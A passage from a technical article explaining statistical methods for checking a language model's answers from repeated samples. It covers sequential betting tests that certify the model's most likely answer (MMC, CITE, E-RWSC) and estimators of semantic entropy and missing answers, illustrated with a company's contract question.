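n ≥ (2/δ²) × ln((k − 1)/α)

With five possible answers, a margin of 0.2 and an error level of 5%, this is 50 × ln 80 = 219.1, which rounds up to 220 samples. The number of possible answers matters much less than the margin. Having a thousand possible answers would raise the requirement to 496 samples, while halving the margin to 0.1 would raise it to 877.

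The formula overestimates how many samples are needed. A sharper bound in the same paper uses the probabilities themselves instead of only their difference, and gives 108 samples for the company's example. A normal approximation suggests that about 65 would be enough.

A bigger problem is that the overseer has to know the margin before drawing any samples. If it draws 220 samples because it assumes a margin of 20 points, it has no protection if the true margin is smaller. With two answers at 50.5% and 49.5%, the less likely one would win about 44% of the time. The overseer needs a test that uses the samples themselves as evidence of the margin.

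### Betting against the claim

An e-process can provide this, and the easiest way to build one is as a bet. Suppose the company chooses a candidate answer before sampling and wants to reject the claim that the candidate's probability is at most one half. It starts with an imaginary $1. Before each sample, it bets a fraction f of its money, at even odds, that the sample will match the candidate. A match multiplies the money by 1 + f, and a mismatch multiplies it by 1 − f.

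If the candidate's probability is p, each bet multiplies the money by 1 + f(2p − 1) on average, which is at most 1 when p is one half or less. So if the claim is true, no choice of stakes makes money on average, and a large gain is evidence that the claim is false.

In 1939 the mathematician Jean Ville published an inequality that shows how strong this evidence is. If the claim is true, the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. To see why, suppose the company stops betting when it reaches $20, or after N samples if it never does. Its average final amount is still at most $1, because stopping is the same as staking nothing from then on. The money can't fall below zero, so the average is also at least $20 times the probability of having reached $20. That probability is therefore at most 1/20. This holds for any N, so the limit applies however long the betting continues.

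This is why the test is *anytime-valid*. The company can check its money after every sample and stop when the evidence looks good, when the budget runs out or when someone needs an answer. It can also resume the next day. Whatever the reason for stopping, the money can be at $20 then only if it reached $20 at some point, and Ville's inequality already limits the chance of that. Repeated significance tests have no such limit. For an error level of 1%, the company would wait for $100.

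The stakes don't affect the error guarantee, but they greatly affect the number of samples needed. The table compares four ways of betting at the 5% level. Its last column applies them to the company's original ten answers about the notice period, assuming the company had chosen "30 days" beforehand and the one mismatch came early.

| Stake | Straight matches needed to reach $20 | Money after nine matches and one mismatch |
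|---|---|---|
| Everything | 5 | $0 |
| 90% | 5 | $32.30 |
| Half | 8 | $19.20 |
| A mixture of stakes | 7 | $18.50 |

Staking everything doubles the money with each match, turning $1 into $32 after five. This is equivalent to the no-disagreement rule, since a single mismatch loses all the money and leaves nothing to bet. Staking 90% corresponds to Wald's test of a 50% match rate against a 95% match rate.

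The 90% stake looks best here only because the model agreed so often. One mismatch cancels about 3.6 matches, so if the true match rate, p, is 70%, the company will lose money in the long run even though the candidate has a majority. A 50% stake also loses money in the long run if p is below about 63%. Money grows fastest with a stake of 2p − 1, which is 40% when p is 70%, but the company doesn't know p.

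The company can avoid guessing the rate by using a mixture, which divides its $1 equally among many imaginary bettors. Each bettor assumes a different rate θ between one half and 1 and stakes a fraction 2θ − 1 of their money on each match. Bettors who guess badly lose their share, while those who guess well make the total grow. After n straight matches, the total is (2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1)/(n + 1) dollars, which is $18.14 after six matches and $31.88 after seven. The mixture eventually makes money if the true rate is above one half.

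As with the agreement tests, the overseer has to choose the candidate answer before the test. An overseer who has no candidate can draw a pilot sample, use its most common answer, and leave the pilot out of the test.

A pilot of one sample may pick the wrong candidate. If a model splits 60:40 between two answers, one sample picks the leading answer 60% of the time, and even a pilot of 21 picks it only 83% of the time. With an 80:20 split, five samples pick it 94% of the time. The test will seldom certify a wrong candidate, so a bad pick usually leads to a false alarm rather than false trust.

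### Following the leader: the Martingale Majority Certificate

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan designed a test that needs no pilot, the *Martingale Majority Certificate* (MMC). Before each new sample, it takes the most common answer so far as the leader and the next most common as the runner-up. It then makes two bets with separate pots of money:

- The bet against the runner-up wins if the new sample matches the leader and loses if it matches the runner-up. Any other answer leaves the pot unchanged.
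- The bet against the rest wins if the new sample matches the leader and loses if it matches neither of the two. The runner-up leaves this pot unchanged.

At the 5% level, the test stops when both pots hold at least $20 and certifies that the leader is more likely than the runner-up and more likely than all the remaining answers combined. The leader is then the mode, but it may not have a majority. For example, an answer with a probability of 45% would qualify if the runner-up had 40% and the remaining answers had 15% combined.

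The company's "$12,000" would not qualify because it has 36%, while the three sums left after removing the runner-up have 48% combined. A more general version of the test bets against several runners-up separately. With two runners-up, the remaining sums have 32% combined, so "$12,000" qualifies.

The test needs no pilot because it places each bet before drawing the sample that settles it. But the leader can change during a run, and *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proof of the error guarantee doesn't cover this. Suppose two answers have probabilities of 51% and 49%. While the first leads, the bets on it are slightly favourable and its pots may grow. If the second then takes the lead, the pots pass to it. The proof assumes that every bet was fair or unfavourable, but the earlier bets on the first answer were favourable.

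The gap may not matter much in practice. When Ota and colleagues simulated MMC with a 5% error level, it certified a wrong candidate in at most 1.4% of runs. They also describe a repair that keeps separate accounts for each combination of leader and runners-up and divides the error level among them. This restores the guarantee but requires more samples.

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan tested MMC on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, with an error level of 10% and a cap of 100 samples. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, used 74.9 samples per problem on average and was 62.2% accurate, the same as with all 100. The even smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B used 86.5. These savings are much smaller than those reported for ConSol, which was run without the error guarantee.

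### Certifying the mode directly: CITE

MMC can miss a clear favourite when the rest of the probability is spread over many unlikely answers. Ota and colleagues' CITE test certifies only that a candidate is the mode, so the candidate can have 24% of the probability as long as every rival has less. The overseer must fix the candidate beforehand, as with the simple bet.

The difficulty with testing for the mode is that the strongest rival may not have appeared yet. CITE deals with this by combining three components, each of which uses a third of the error level:

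- *A bet against the most common rival.* A match with the candidate wins, a match with the rival loses, and other answers change nothing. At a 5% error level the pot has to reach $60.
- *A lower limit on the candidate's probability.* CITE finds it by betting against every possible value and keeping those that the bets haven't ruled out.
- *An upper limit on the probability of any single answer that hasn't appeared.* After t samples, this is the smallest u for which (1 − u)ᵗ/u is at most a third of the error level.

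CITE certifies the candidate when the pot against its most common rival has reached $60 and the candidate's lower limit is above the upper limit for unseen answers. It doesn't have to check less common rivals, because the pot against any of them would be larger.

At a 5% error level, an unseen answer could still have a probability of almost 40% after 10 samples, about 12% after 50 and 7% after 100. The formula works for any number of possible answers because it divides the allowed error among them in proportion to their probabilities, which add up to 1.

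If a certified candidate isn't the mode, some rival is at least as likely. If that rival has appeared, the pot against it must have reached $60, which happens with probability at most 1/60. If it hasn't appeared, at least one of the two limits must be wrong, and each is wrong with probability at most 1/60. The probability of a false certification is therefore at most 3/60, or 5%.

Ota and colleagues also proved how the average number of samples grows. For a candidate with probability p and margin δ, it is at most a constant times

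(ln(1/α) + ln(1/δ))/δ² + (ln(1/α) + ln(1/p))/p

The first term accounts for the samples needed to separate the candidate from its closest rival, and the second for those needed to rule out unseen rivals. Neither term depends on the number of possible answers.

They then proved a lower limit for any test with the same guarantee. For the hardest answer distributions with a given p and δ, where p is at most one half, the average number of samples is at least a constant times ln(1/α) × (p/δ² + 1/p). To see where 1/p comes from, suppose "$12,000" had only 18% of the probability and a sum that hadn't yet appeared had the other 18%. The company could distinguish this from its actual situation only by noticing that "$12,000" came up half as often, and the rarer an answer is, the more samples that takes. The two formulas nearly agree unless p is small, when the first term of the upper limit may be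 too high. Because the constants are unknown or loose, an overseer can use the formulas to see what affects the number of samples needed, but not to calculate that number.

In simulations at a 5% error level, CITE needed an average of 41 samples to certify a leading answer with 60% of the probability and a 45-point margin. It needed 90 for an answer with 24% and a 21.5-point margin, and 259 for one with 35% and a 15-point margin. MMC almost never certified the 35% answer, even with 2,048 samples, but it did eventually certify the 24% answer. The two-bet version of MMC could do that only by error, so the simulation may have used a version that tracks more runners-up.

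Ota and colleagues also tested CITE on answers from two open models, Qwen3-30B and gpt-oss-20b. The questions came from the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, science olympiad problems and 72 emergency-room cases in which the model chose an urgency level and said where the patient should go next. For each question they collected 1,000 answers, then simulated many runs by drawing from that pool. The table shows the share of questions certified with up to 1,024 samples and, in brackets, the average number of samples in runs that ended with a certificate.

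| Questions | Model | CITE | MMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | Qwen3-30B | 94% (114) | 80% (58) |
| AIME 2026 | gpt-oss-20b | 83% (177) | 55% (91) |
| Science olympiad | Qwen3-30B | 56% (436) | 28% (139) |
| Science olympiad | gpt-oss-20b | 48% (495) | 20% (24) |
| Emergency room | Qwen3-30B | 100% (12) | 100% (9) |
| Emergency room | gpt-oss-20b | 92% (128) | 86% (111) |

CITE certified more questions than MMC wherever the answers were scattered. MMC's averages are lower, but they leave out the harder questions it failed to certify, so they don't show that it is more efficient.

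Two features of the experiment make it hard to apply these numbers elsewhere. The candidate was always the most common answer in the pool, so the results leave out the samples a pilot would need and the risk of choosing the wrong candidate. For the mathematics and science questions, the prompts also told Qwen3-30B to use fewer than 100 tokens and gpt-oss-20b not to show its reasoning. This probably made the answers more scattered than in normal use, and certification takes more samples when answers are more scattered.

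Being able to stop sampling at any time made CITE certify slightly fewer questions. With 256 samples, it certified 83% of the AIME questions for Qwen3-30B, while a test by the statisticians Ilmun Kim and Aaditya Ramdas, which requires a fixed number of samples, certified 88%.

CITE also has a variant that weights each answer by a confidence score. In the experiments, this score was the probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer. An overseer with black-box access can't see that probability. The weights made little difference in most cases. They change what the test certifies, because the answer with the highest weighted probability may not be the one the model gives most often.

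### Testing every answer at once: E-RWSC

An overseer with no candidate answer could instead run a separate bet for each answer that appears. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (Singh and Chowdhury, 2026) describes such a test, E-RWSC, which certifies that an answer has a majority.

When an answer first appears, the test opens an account for it with $1. Betting starts with the next sample, because an answer always matches itself on its first appearance. The test divides the error level among the accounts in order of appearance, with half going to the first answer, a sixth to the second, a twelfth to the third and so on. These fractions never add up to more than 1, however many answers there are. At a 5% error level, the first answer's account must therefore reach $40, the second's $120 and the third's $240.

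This replaces the pilot with one unused sample per answer and a higher threshold. It needs few extra samples if the model's most likely answer appears first, as it usually will when that answer has a large majority.

The name stands for "reward-weighted self-consistency", because a *reward model*, a separate model that scores the quality of responses, helps to set the stakes. For each answer, the test estimates the probability of another match from the matches so far, treating the answer's share of the reward scores as four extra samples. If the estimate is θ, the test stakes 2θ − 1, limited to between 0 and 80%. A bad reward model can delay a certificate by making the stakes poor, but it can't invalidate one, because no stake set before the sample makes money on average if the answer lacks a majority.

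The reward model may not help much in deciding when to stop sampling either. Singh and Chowdhury tried four reward models of very different quality with Qwen2.5-3B on MATH-500, and the average number of samples stayed between 15.5 and 15.7. An overseer without a reward model could probably use plain answer frequencies and lose little.

They compared several stopping rules on the same questions at a 10% error level. The accuracy figures include questions on which a rule reached its cap and returned its best guess without a certificate.

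| Rule | Accuracy, cap of 24 | Average samples | Accuracy, cap of 512 | Average samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no early stopping | 74.8% | 24 | 77.4% | 512 |
| ConSol | 75.4% | 8.0 | 74.8% | 12.3 |
| CITE | 75.4% | 21.7 | 77.4% | 124.9 |
| MMC | 75.4% | about 20 | 77.4% | 217.8 |
| E-RWSC | 74.4% | 15.6 | 78.0% | 196.1 |

E-RWSC used fewer samples than CITE with the low cap but many more with the high one. At the high cap, it failed to certify an answer for 174 of the 500 questions, mostly because no answer had a clear majority, and it used all 512 samples on each of them. CITE could stop early on many of these because it only requires one answer to be more common than each of the others. ConSol, which gives no such certificate, used by far the fewest samples, but its accuracy was about three points lower at the high cap.

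The realised error rate of E-RWSC was zero at every error level up to 40%, which suggests that the test is very cautious. However, the check was not independent, because Singh and Chowdhury judged whether a certified answer really had a majority by its frequency in the same 512 samples that the test had used as evidence.

The tests differ in what they certify and how they choose a candidate. The last column assumes a 5% error level and a model that always gives the same answer.

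| Test | What it certifies | Candidate | Cost of choosing the candidate | Length of a unanimous run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple bet with a mixture of stakes | A majority | Fixed beforehand | A pilot, if the overseer has no candidate | 7, plus any pilot |
| MMC | More likely than the runner-up, and than all the rest combined | The current leader | No pilot, but a gap in the proof | 7 |
| CITE | The mode | Fixed beforehand | A pilot, if the overseer has no candidate | 9, plus any pilot |
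| E-RWSC | A majority | Any answer that appears | One unused sample per answer and higher thresholds | 8 |

### Why small margins are expensive

After n samples, the leading answer is ahead of the runner-up by about n times the margin δ. Chance moves this lead up or down by an amount that grows with √n. For the lead to exceed the chance variation by a fixed factor, n has to grow in proportion to 1/δ², so halving the margin quadruples the number of samples needed.

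No improvement in the betting can avoid this. If the top two answers have probabilities p₁ and p₂ and the margin between them is small, the average number of samples is about

2(p₁ + p₂)/(p₁ − p₂)² × ln(1/α)

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan derived this expression as an estimate of how long MMC takes. Ota and colleagues derived the same expression as a minimum for any test that certifies the mode with error level α and is sure to finish. The next table uses the exact form of that minimum for a model that splits its probability between two answers, assuming an error level of 5% and a cost of 8 cents per response.

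| Split between two answers | Margin | Minimum average samples | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90:10 | 80 points | 8 | $0.65 |
| 80:20 | 60 points | 16 | $1.25 |
| 70:30 | 40 points | 36 | $2.90 |
| 60:40 | 20 points | 149 | $12 |
| 55:45 | 10 points | 598 | $48 |
| 51:49 | 2 points | 15,000 | $1,200 |

For the company's question about the cost of ending the contract, the minimum is about 76 samples. Majority voting would need fewer, about 65, because it relies on the company already knowing the margin.

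A looser error level saves far fewer samples than a larger margin does. Raising it from 1% to 5% reduces the minimum by about a third. In practice the saving can be smaller, because questions that reach the cap use the same number of samples at any error level. When Singh and Chowdhury raised the error level of E-RWSC from 5% to 40%, with a cap of 64, the average fell only from 34 samples to 30.

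When the margin is small, certifying which answer the model favours is rarely worth the samples it takes. A model that splits 51:49 is close to undecided, so knowing which answer is ahead would barely help the company choose between them. If the company only cares about leads above a certain size, it can test whether an answer's probability exceeds a threshold higher than one half. For example, an answer with more than 60% of the probability leads every rival by more than 20 points. The company can test the claim "at most 60%" with the same bets if it adjusts the odds to match.

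Training can also increase the margin. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan trained models on their own answers, without labels, and rewarded them when their most common answer clearly led the runner-up. After this training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B needed 61.2 samples per problem instead of 86.5, and its majority-vote accuracy rose from about 37% to 81%.

However, this kind of training favours whichever answer the model already gives most often, whether or not it is right. If it tripled the odds of "$12,000" in the company's example, the probability would rise from 36% to 63%, and the minimum number of samples needed for the certificate would fall from 76 to about 13. The company would know no more about what ending the contract would cost.

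### A certificate says nothing about correctness

Like the agreement tests, these certificates use only the model's own answers and assume that the samples are independent. In the experiment with Qwen3-30B, the speed of certification on individual AIME questions depended little on whether the model was right.

| Margin | CITE's average samples | Model's leading answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
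| 100 points | 9 | 441 | 441 |
| 100 points | 9 | 243 | 393 |
| 70 points | 19 | 12 | 107 |
| 69 points | 19 | 896 | 896 |
| 39 points | 65 | 32 | 178 |
| 20 points | 242 | 70 | 70 |
| 15 points | 360 | 156 | 156 |

On the question whose correct answer is 393, the model answered 243 all 1,000 times. CITE certified 243 as the model's favourite answer after nine samples, the minimum it needs for any certificate. The certificate was valid even though 243 is wrong, because it covers only which answer the model favours. On the question whose correct answer is 70, the model favoured the correct answer, but CITE needed 242 samples to certify that.

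In the comparison on MATH-500 with a cap of 512, E-RWSC's certified answers were right 94.5% of the time, against 88.9% for MMC and 83.7% for CITE. Singh and Chowdhury present this as an advantage of their test, but much of the difference probably comes from which questions each test certifies. E-RWSC requires a majority, so it certified only 326 of the 500 questions, and about 18 of those answers were wrong. CITE certified 429, of which about 70 were wrong, but it also certified about 50 more correct answers than E-RWSC did.

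The cap on samples affects these figures too. With a cap of 24, 99.2% of E-RWSC's certified answers were right, because only questions on which a very large majority of samples agreed could be certified that early. Raising the cap to 512 at the same error level allowed certification on questions where the model was less consistent, and accuracy among the certified answers fell by almost five points.

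## Measuring how widely the answers vary

A certificate identifies the model's most probable answer but gives little information about the others. The company might establish that "$12,000" is the model's most probable figure for ending the contract early, without learning whether the rest of the probability is spread over two other figures or dozens. A lawyer can check two alternatives quickly, but dozens would suggest that the model is guessing.

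*Semantic entropy* measures this spread with a single number. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced it for language models in 2023, and it has become a common way to look for answers that a model has made up. The question here is how many samples it takes to measure the entropy. Testing whether low entropy predicts correctness is a separate task that requires labels.

### Semantic entropy in three steps

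The overseer samples several answers to the same question, groups those that have the same meaning, and calculates the entropy of the groups:

entropy = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the probability of each group and ln is the natural logarithm. The entropy is zero if the model always gives the same answer, and ln k if it gives k answers equally often. Raising e to the power of the entropy therefore gives a more intuitive figure, the number of equally likely answers that would have the same entropy.

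The model answers the company's cost question with "$12,000" 36% of the time and with each of four other sums 16% of the time. These answers have an entropy of 1.54, so they are about as varied as 4.7 equally likely ones.

The company doesn't know these probabilities, so it has to use the shares in its sample instead. Suppose it asks ten times and gets "$12,000" five times, "$15,000" twice, "$9,500" twice and "$18,000" once. The fifth sum doesn't appear. With shares of 50%, 20%, 20% and 10%, the estimate is

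0.347 + 0.322 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 1.22

This corresponds to 3.4 equally likely answers, so the model looks more certain than it is.

In early work on semantic entropy, researchers usually drew ten samples. They typically drew these at temperature 1 and took the answer to be judged from a separate run at temperature 0.1. Using ten samples was a convention that limited the computation needed, with no bound on the error.

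### Why a small sample makes the model look more certain

A sample of ten from this distribution misses at least one of the five sums about 59% of the time, so the company's sample wasn't especially unlucky. A missing answer adds nothing to the estimate, and its share goes to the answers that did appear. Even when all five appear, chance usually makes their shares more uneven than the true probabilities, which also lowers the estimate. Over all possible samples of ten, the count-based estimate averages 1.31, about 15% below the true value.

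A standard approximation for this shortfall is (k − 1)/(2n), for k possible answers and n samples. With five possible answers, it is about 0.2 at ten samples and 0.02 at a hundred. When there are many more possible answers than samples, the approximation fails and the shortfall gets worse. Ten samples can never give an estimate above ln 10, or about 2.30, even if the model could produce thousands of different answers.

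Access to token probabilities wouldn't solve this. The original version of semantic entropy weights each group by the probabilities of its responses, but it still leaves out groups that haven't appeared. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) found that this version underestimated entropy by nearly as much as the count-based version did.

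### Correcting for answers that haven't appeared

The sample contains a clue about what it has missed. If many answers have appeared exactly once, there are probably others like them that haven't appeared at all. The statistician I. J. Good published an estimate based on this idea in 1953, now known as the Good-Turing estimate:

missing mass ≈ number of answers seen exactly once / number of samples

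The *missing mass* is the total probability of all the answers that haven't appeared, and the sample's *coverage* is the remaining probability. In the company's sample, only "$18,000" appeared exactly once, so the estimated missing mass is 1/10, or 10%, and the estimated coverage is 90%. The true missing mass is 16%, the probability of the fifth sum. The missing-mass estimate is for all unseen answers together and can be too low, whereas CITE's bound limits the probability of any single unseen answer.

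In 2003, the statisticians Anne Chao and Tsung-Jen Shen used coverage to correct entropy estimates in work on species diversity. Their method multiplies each observed share in the count-based estimate by the coverage, which leaves room for unseen answers. It then divides each answer's contribution by the probability that such an answer would appear at least once in the sample. If that probability is 61%, for example, the method divides the contribution by 0.61 to account for similar answers that didn't appear.

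| Answer | Times seen | Share × coverage | Chance of appearing in ten samples | Plain contribution | Corrected contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | 5 | 45% | 99.7% | 0.347 | 0.360 |
| $15,000 | 2 | 18% | 86% | 0.322 | 0.358 |
| $9,500 | 2 | 18% | 86% | 0.322 | 0.358 |
| $18,000 | 1 | 9% | 61% | 0.230 | 0.355 |
| Total | 10 | 90% | | 1.22 | 1.43 |

The corrected estimate of 1.43 closes about two thirds of the gap to the true value of 1.54.

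The correction can also overshoot. For the company's nine answers of "30 days" and one of "60 days", the plain estimate is 0.33 and the corrected one is 0.53. If the true probabilities are 80%, 15% and 5%, the entropy is 0.61, so the corrected estimate is closer. But a model that answers "60 days" only 1% of the time and "30 days" otherwise would produce the same sample about 9% of the time. Its entropy is 0.06, so the correction makes the estimate worse.

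If all ten answers match, the correction has no effect. No answer appears exactly once, so the estimated missing mass is zero, and so are both entropy estimates. But by the no-disagreement rule, ten matches are compatible with a disagreement rate of up to 26%. If that 26% were spread evenly over a thousand rare answers, the entropy would be about 2.4, well above that of the cost question. A low estimate from a small sample is therefore much weaker evidence than a high one.

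An overseer may also want to know how many different answers the model could give. McCabe and colleagues estimate this by dividing the number of different answers seen by the coverage. For the cost question, this gives 4/0.9, or 4.4, when the true number is five. Their method treats coverage as the share of possible answers that have appeared, but the Good-Turing formula estimates the total probability of those answers. The two are equal if all answers are equally likely, but can otherwise differ greatly. Suppose one answer has 90% of the probability and a thousand others share the rest. A typical sample of ten contains the common answer nine times and a rare one once, so the method gives 2/0.9, or 2.2, when there are 1,001 possible answers.

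### How much the corrections help in practice

McCabe and colleagues tested these estimates on five open models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters: Gemma-2, Gemma-3, Llama-3.1, Mistral-v0.3 and Phi-3.5. On four sets of questions, they compared estimates from ten samples with a reference value calculated from 100 samples using the models' response probabilities.

They also proposed a "hybrid" correction. It makes a second estimate of the number of possible answers, based on a separate language model's scores for whether each pair of answers matches in meaning. It then takes the larger of this estimate and the Good-Turing figure, and adjusts the entropy for the share of answers that appear to be missing. The hybrid gives a usable result even when all ten answers are different, where the estimated coverage is zero and the Chao-Shen formula breaks down.

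The table gives the average squared difference from the reference value across the five models.

| Questions | Plain estimate | Chao-Shen | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining facts from several documents) | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| POTATO (questions with several correct answers) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 1.79 | 1.08 | 0.77 |

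The hybrid was the most accurate for every model on every set of questions, but its errors are still large. On BioASQ, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) falls from about 1.3 to 0.9. An error of 0.9 is roughly the difference in entropy between having two equally likely answers and having five. Ten samples can separate questions with very consistent answers from those with very scattered ones, but they don't measure entropy precisely, even with the correction.

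The reference value probably makes all three estimates look better than they are. It also comes from a finite sample, so it is likely to be too low as well, particularly for questions with many possible answers. McCabe and colleagues defend it by showing that the later groups of ten samples added little new information.

They also found real cases of overshooting. On three POTATO questions, Gemma-3 had a reference entropy below 0.05 but a corrected estimate at least ten times as high. In each case the model gave only two different answers in 100 samples, and the rare one happened to appear among the first ten.

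### A Bayesian estimate and its stopping rule

*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) uses a Bayesian method that, unlike the estimates above, gives the overseer a way to decide when to stop sampling. The method starts with a prior over the model's answer distribution, updates it after each sample, and calculates both the expected entropy and how uncertain that entropy still is.

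In the simplest version, the overseer knows that there are K possible meanings. The belief is a Dirichlet distribution, which amounts to adding a small imaginary count α to each meaning, including those that haven't appeared. After n samples, with meaning j appearing cⱼ times, the expected entropy is

ψ(n + Kα + 1) − Σ [(cⱼ + α)/(n + Kα)] × ψ(cⱼ + α + 1)

where ψ is the digamma function, a smooth function close to the logarithm.

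The result depends heavily on K. With α set to 1 for illustration, the company's ten answers about the cost give an expected entropy of 1.20 if there are four possible sums, 1.34 if there are five and 1.86 if there are ten. The answers alone don't show which value of K is right.

Ciosek and colleagues deal with this by averaging over different values of K. They learn how common each value is by drawing 100 answers to each of 200 training questions. Nobody has to label which answers are correct, but at 8 cents each, the 20,000 answers would cost $1,600. The method also helps only if the new questions have about as many possible answers as the training questions.

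The method then keeps sampling until the variance of the belief about the entropy falls below a chosen tolerance. With five possible sums, the company's belief has a standard deviation of about 0.13 after ten samples. If the company thought five and ten sums equally likely, the gap between the two estimates would by itself contribute a standard deviation of 0.26. Questions with scattered answers therefore tend to get more samples than questions with consistent answers. The paper reverses this rule in both the text and the algorithm, so that sampling ends once the variance is above the tolerance. Anyone who implemented it as written would stop while the estimate was still poor.

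Ciosek and colleagues tested their estimator on three open models (Llama 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral Small) and four sets of questions. They measured how well entropy separated wrong answers from right ones, using the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. By this measure, their estimator detected wrong answers as well as the original method did with 59% of the samples, or about six instead of ten.

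The Bayesian estimator's advantage over the count-based estimate is largest with very few samples. With one sample per question, its average detection score across the twelve combinations of model and question set was 70%, while the count-based estimate is always zero and so scores 50%, no better than chance. With two samples, the Bayesian estimator scored 75% and the count-based estimate 68%. With five, the scores were 78% and 76%.

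But these results come from the full version of the estimator, which uses the probability of each complete response. If one response has a probability of 30% and another with the same meaning has a probability of 5%, that meaning has a probability of at least 35%. Ciosek and colleagues describe these response probabilities as key to their good results, but an overseer with black-box access doesn't have them. The probabilities would also be of little use for models that reason at length before answering, because any one combination of reasoning and answer has a tiny probability.

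Only the count-based variant can be used in the black-box case. It can still combine prior knowledge with the counts and stop sampling when its uncertainty is low enough, but there is no reason to expect it to need only 59% of the samples. With a single sample it would be useless, because every question would have one answer seen once and so get the same estimate.

### Estimating the entropy or comparing it with a limit

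A stopping rule based on variance continues sampling until the entropy estimate is precise. A monitor usually needs less precision, because it only has to determine whether the entropy is low enough to pass an answer on. Stopping once that is clear can save many samples.

Suppose a question has only two possible answers and the company will trust the model only if the entropy is below 0.5. An entropy of 0.5 corresponds to an 80:20 split. If the company has a reference answer, it can use Wald's test of 80% agreement against 95%, which compares an entropy of 0.50 with one of 0.20. For a model at 95% agreement, the test takes about 31 samples on average. Estimating that model's entropy to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, would take about 630 samples.

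Wald's test also needs far fewer samples when a model clearly fails. A model that gives the reference answer 60% of the time has an entropy of 0.67. The test would usually reject it after about eight samples, whereas estimating its entropy to within 0.05 would take about 60. A rule that stops only when the variance is low would keep sampling long after the decision was clear.

With more than two possible answers, agreement and entropy no longer correspond exactly, but each still limits the other. If no answer has more than 80% of the probability, the entropy is at least 0.5, however many answers there are. The reverse is harder to establish. An answer with 95% of the probability keeps the entropy below 0.35 if there are at most 20 others, but with a thousand others it could reach 0.54. In general, if the leading answer has probability p and there are at most K possible answers, the entropy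 is at most

−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + (1 − p) ln(K − 1)

An overseer who can't limit the number of possible answers can't use samples alone to guarantee that entropy is low. In that case it's probably better to set the threshold on the agreement rate, since the tests for it don't depend on how the other answers are distributed. Entropy is more useful to an auditor who wants to compare questions on which no answer dominates.

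### Using missing mass to decide whether to ask again

An overseer can also use missing mass to decide when to stop sampling a question. If the next sample is unlikely to reveal a new answer, it might be better used on another question. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to produce lists of possible answers that contain the correct one with a chosen probability. The method needs only the model's outputs and a set of questions labelled with correct answers.

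To decide whether to ask again, the method estimates how much one more sample would reduce the missing mass:

expected reduction ≈ 2 × number of answers seen exactly twice / (number of samples)²

In the company's ten answers about the cost, "$15,000" and "$9,500" each appeared twice, so the estimated reduction from the next sample is 4/100, or 4 percentage points. The true figure is about 2.6 points, because the next sample has a 16% chance of revealing the one missing sum, and that would remove all 16 points. The method stops sampling when the expected reduction falls below a limit chosen so that the average number of samples per question fits the budget.

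The paper writes the reduction as a negative change, which rises towards zero as sampling continues. Its printed rule stops sampling when the change falls below the limit, but the inequality should point the other way, as with the Bayesian rule. The estimate is also zero until some answer has appeared exactly twice, so an overseer should set a minimum number of samples before using it. Noorani and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are hard to make from very few samples.

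The second part of the method, *conformal prediction*, decides which answers to put on the list. Each answer in the sample gets a score of 1 minus its estimated probability. The list can also include an entry for "everything else", which stands for all the answers that haven't appeared and has a score of 2 minus the estimated missing mass. For the cost question, the scores are

- 0.55 for "$12,000";
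- 0.82 for "$15,000" and "$9,500";
- 0.91 for "$18,000";
- 1.90 for "everything else".

The overseer calculates the score of the correct answer for each labelled question, using the score for "everything else" if the correct answer didn't appear in the sample. To cover 90% of correct answers with 200 labelled questions, the overseer uses the 181st lowest score as the cut-off. The list for a new question contains everything that scores at or below the cut-off. If the cut-off were 0.85, the company's list would contain "$12,000", "$15,000" and "$9,500". If it were 1.95, the list would contain all four sums and "everything else", which would give the company almost no information.

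The correct answer is guaranteed to be on the list, or covered by "everything else", at least 90% of the time, provided the new questions are of the same kind as the labelled ones. Unlike the tests so far, this guarantee is about correctness, and it holds even if the model is often wrong, because the cut-off comes from real labels. The 90% is an average over questions, so it may not hold for a particular question or type of list.

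On a set of questions about dates, with a 90% target, the method achieved 90% coverage, but 72% of its lists included "everything else" and so counted as correct automatically. The other 28% contained only specific answers, and about 64% of those lists (18 of every 28) included the correct one. A company that assumed such a list had a 90% chance of containing the right answer would overestimate that chance by about 26 percentage points.

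The method needed "everything else" less often than earlier ones. On school mathematics problems with a 95% target, it used the entry on 16% of lists, compared with 61% and 70% for two earlier methods with the same average number of samples. Some of the improvement comes from longer lists. Noorani and colleagues tested GPT-4o on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, with a 60% target. A simple version with a fixed number of samples used "everything else" on 16% of lists. Choosing the number of samples adaptively reduced this to 11%, and adding the new scores reduced it to 4%, but the average list grew from 0.85 answers to 3.5.

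### The cost and errors of grouping answers

All these estimates depend on which answers the overseer treats as the same. For dates and sums of money, a short program can usually put the answers into a standard format. For full sentences, researchers typically use a second model to check whether each of two answers implies the other, and group them if so.

Ten answers form 45 pairs, so checking every pair in both directions takes 90 calls to the second model. A hundred answers take 9,900 calls. Each call is short, but the number of calls grows with the square of the number of samples, while the compute needed for sampling grows in proportion to the number of samples. The usual shortcut is to compare each new answer with the existing groups and add it to the first one that matches. If all ten answers match, this takes only 18 calls.

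The shortcut can make the result depend on the order of the answers. Suppose the second model matches "30 days" with "about a month", and "about a month" with "31 days", but doesn't match "30 days" with "31 days". Whether the answers form one group or two then depends on which comes first.

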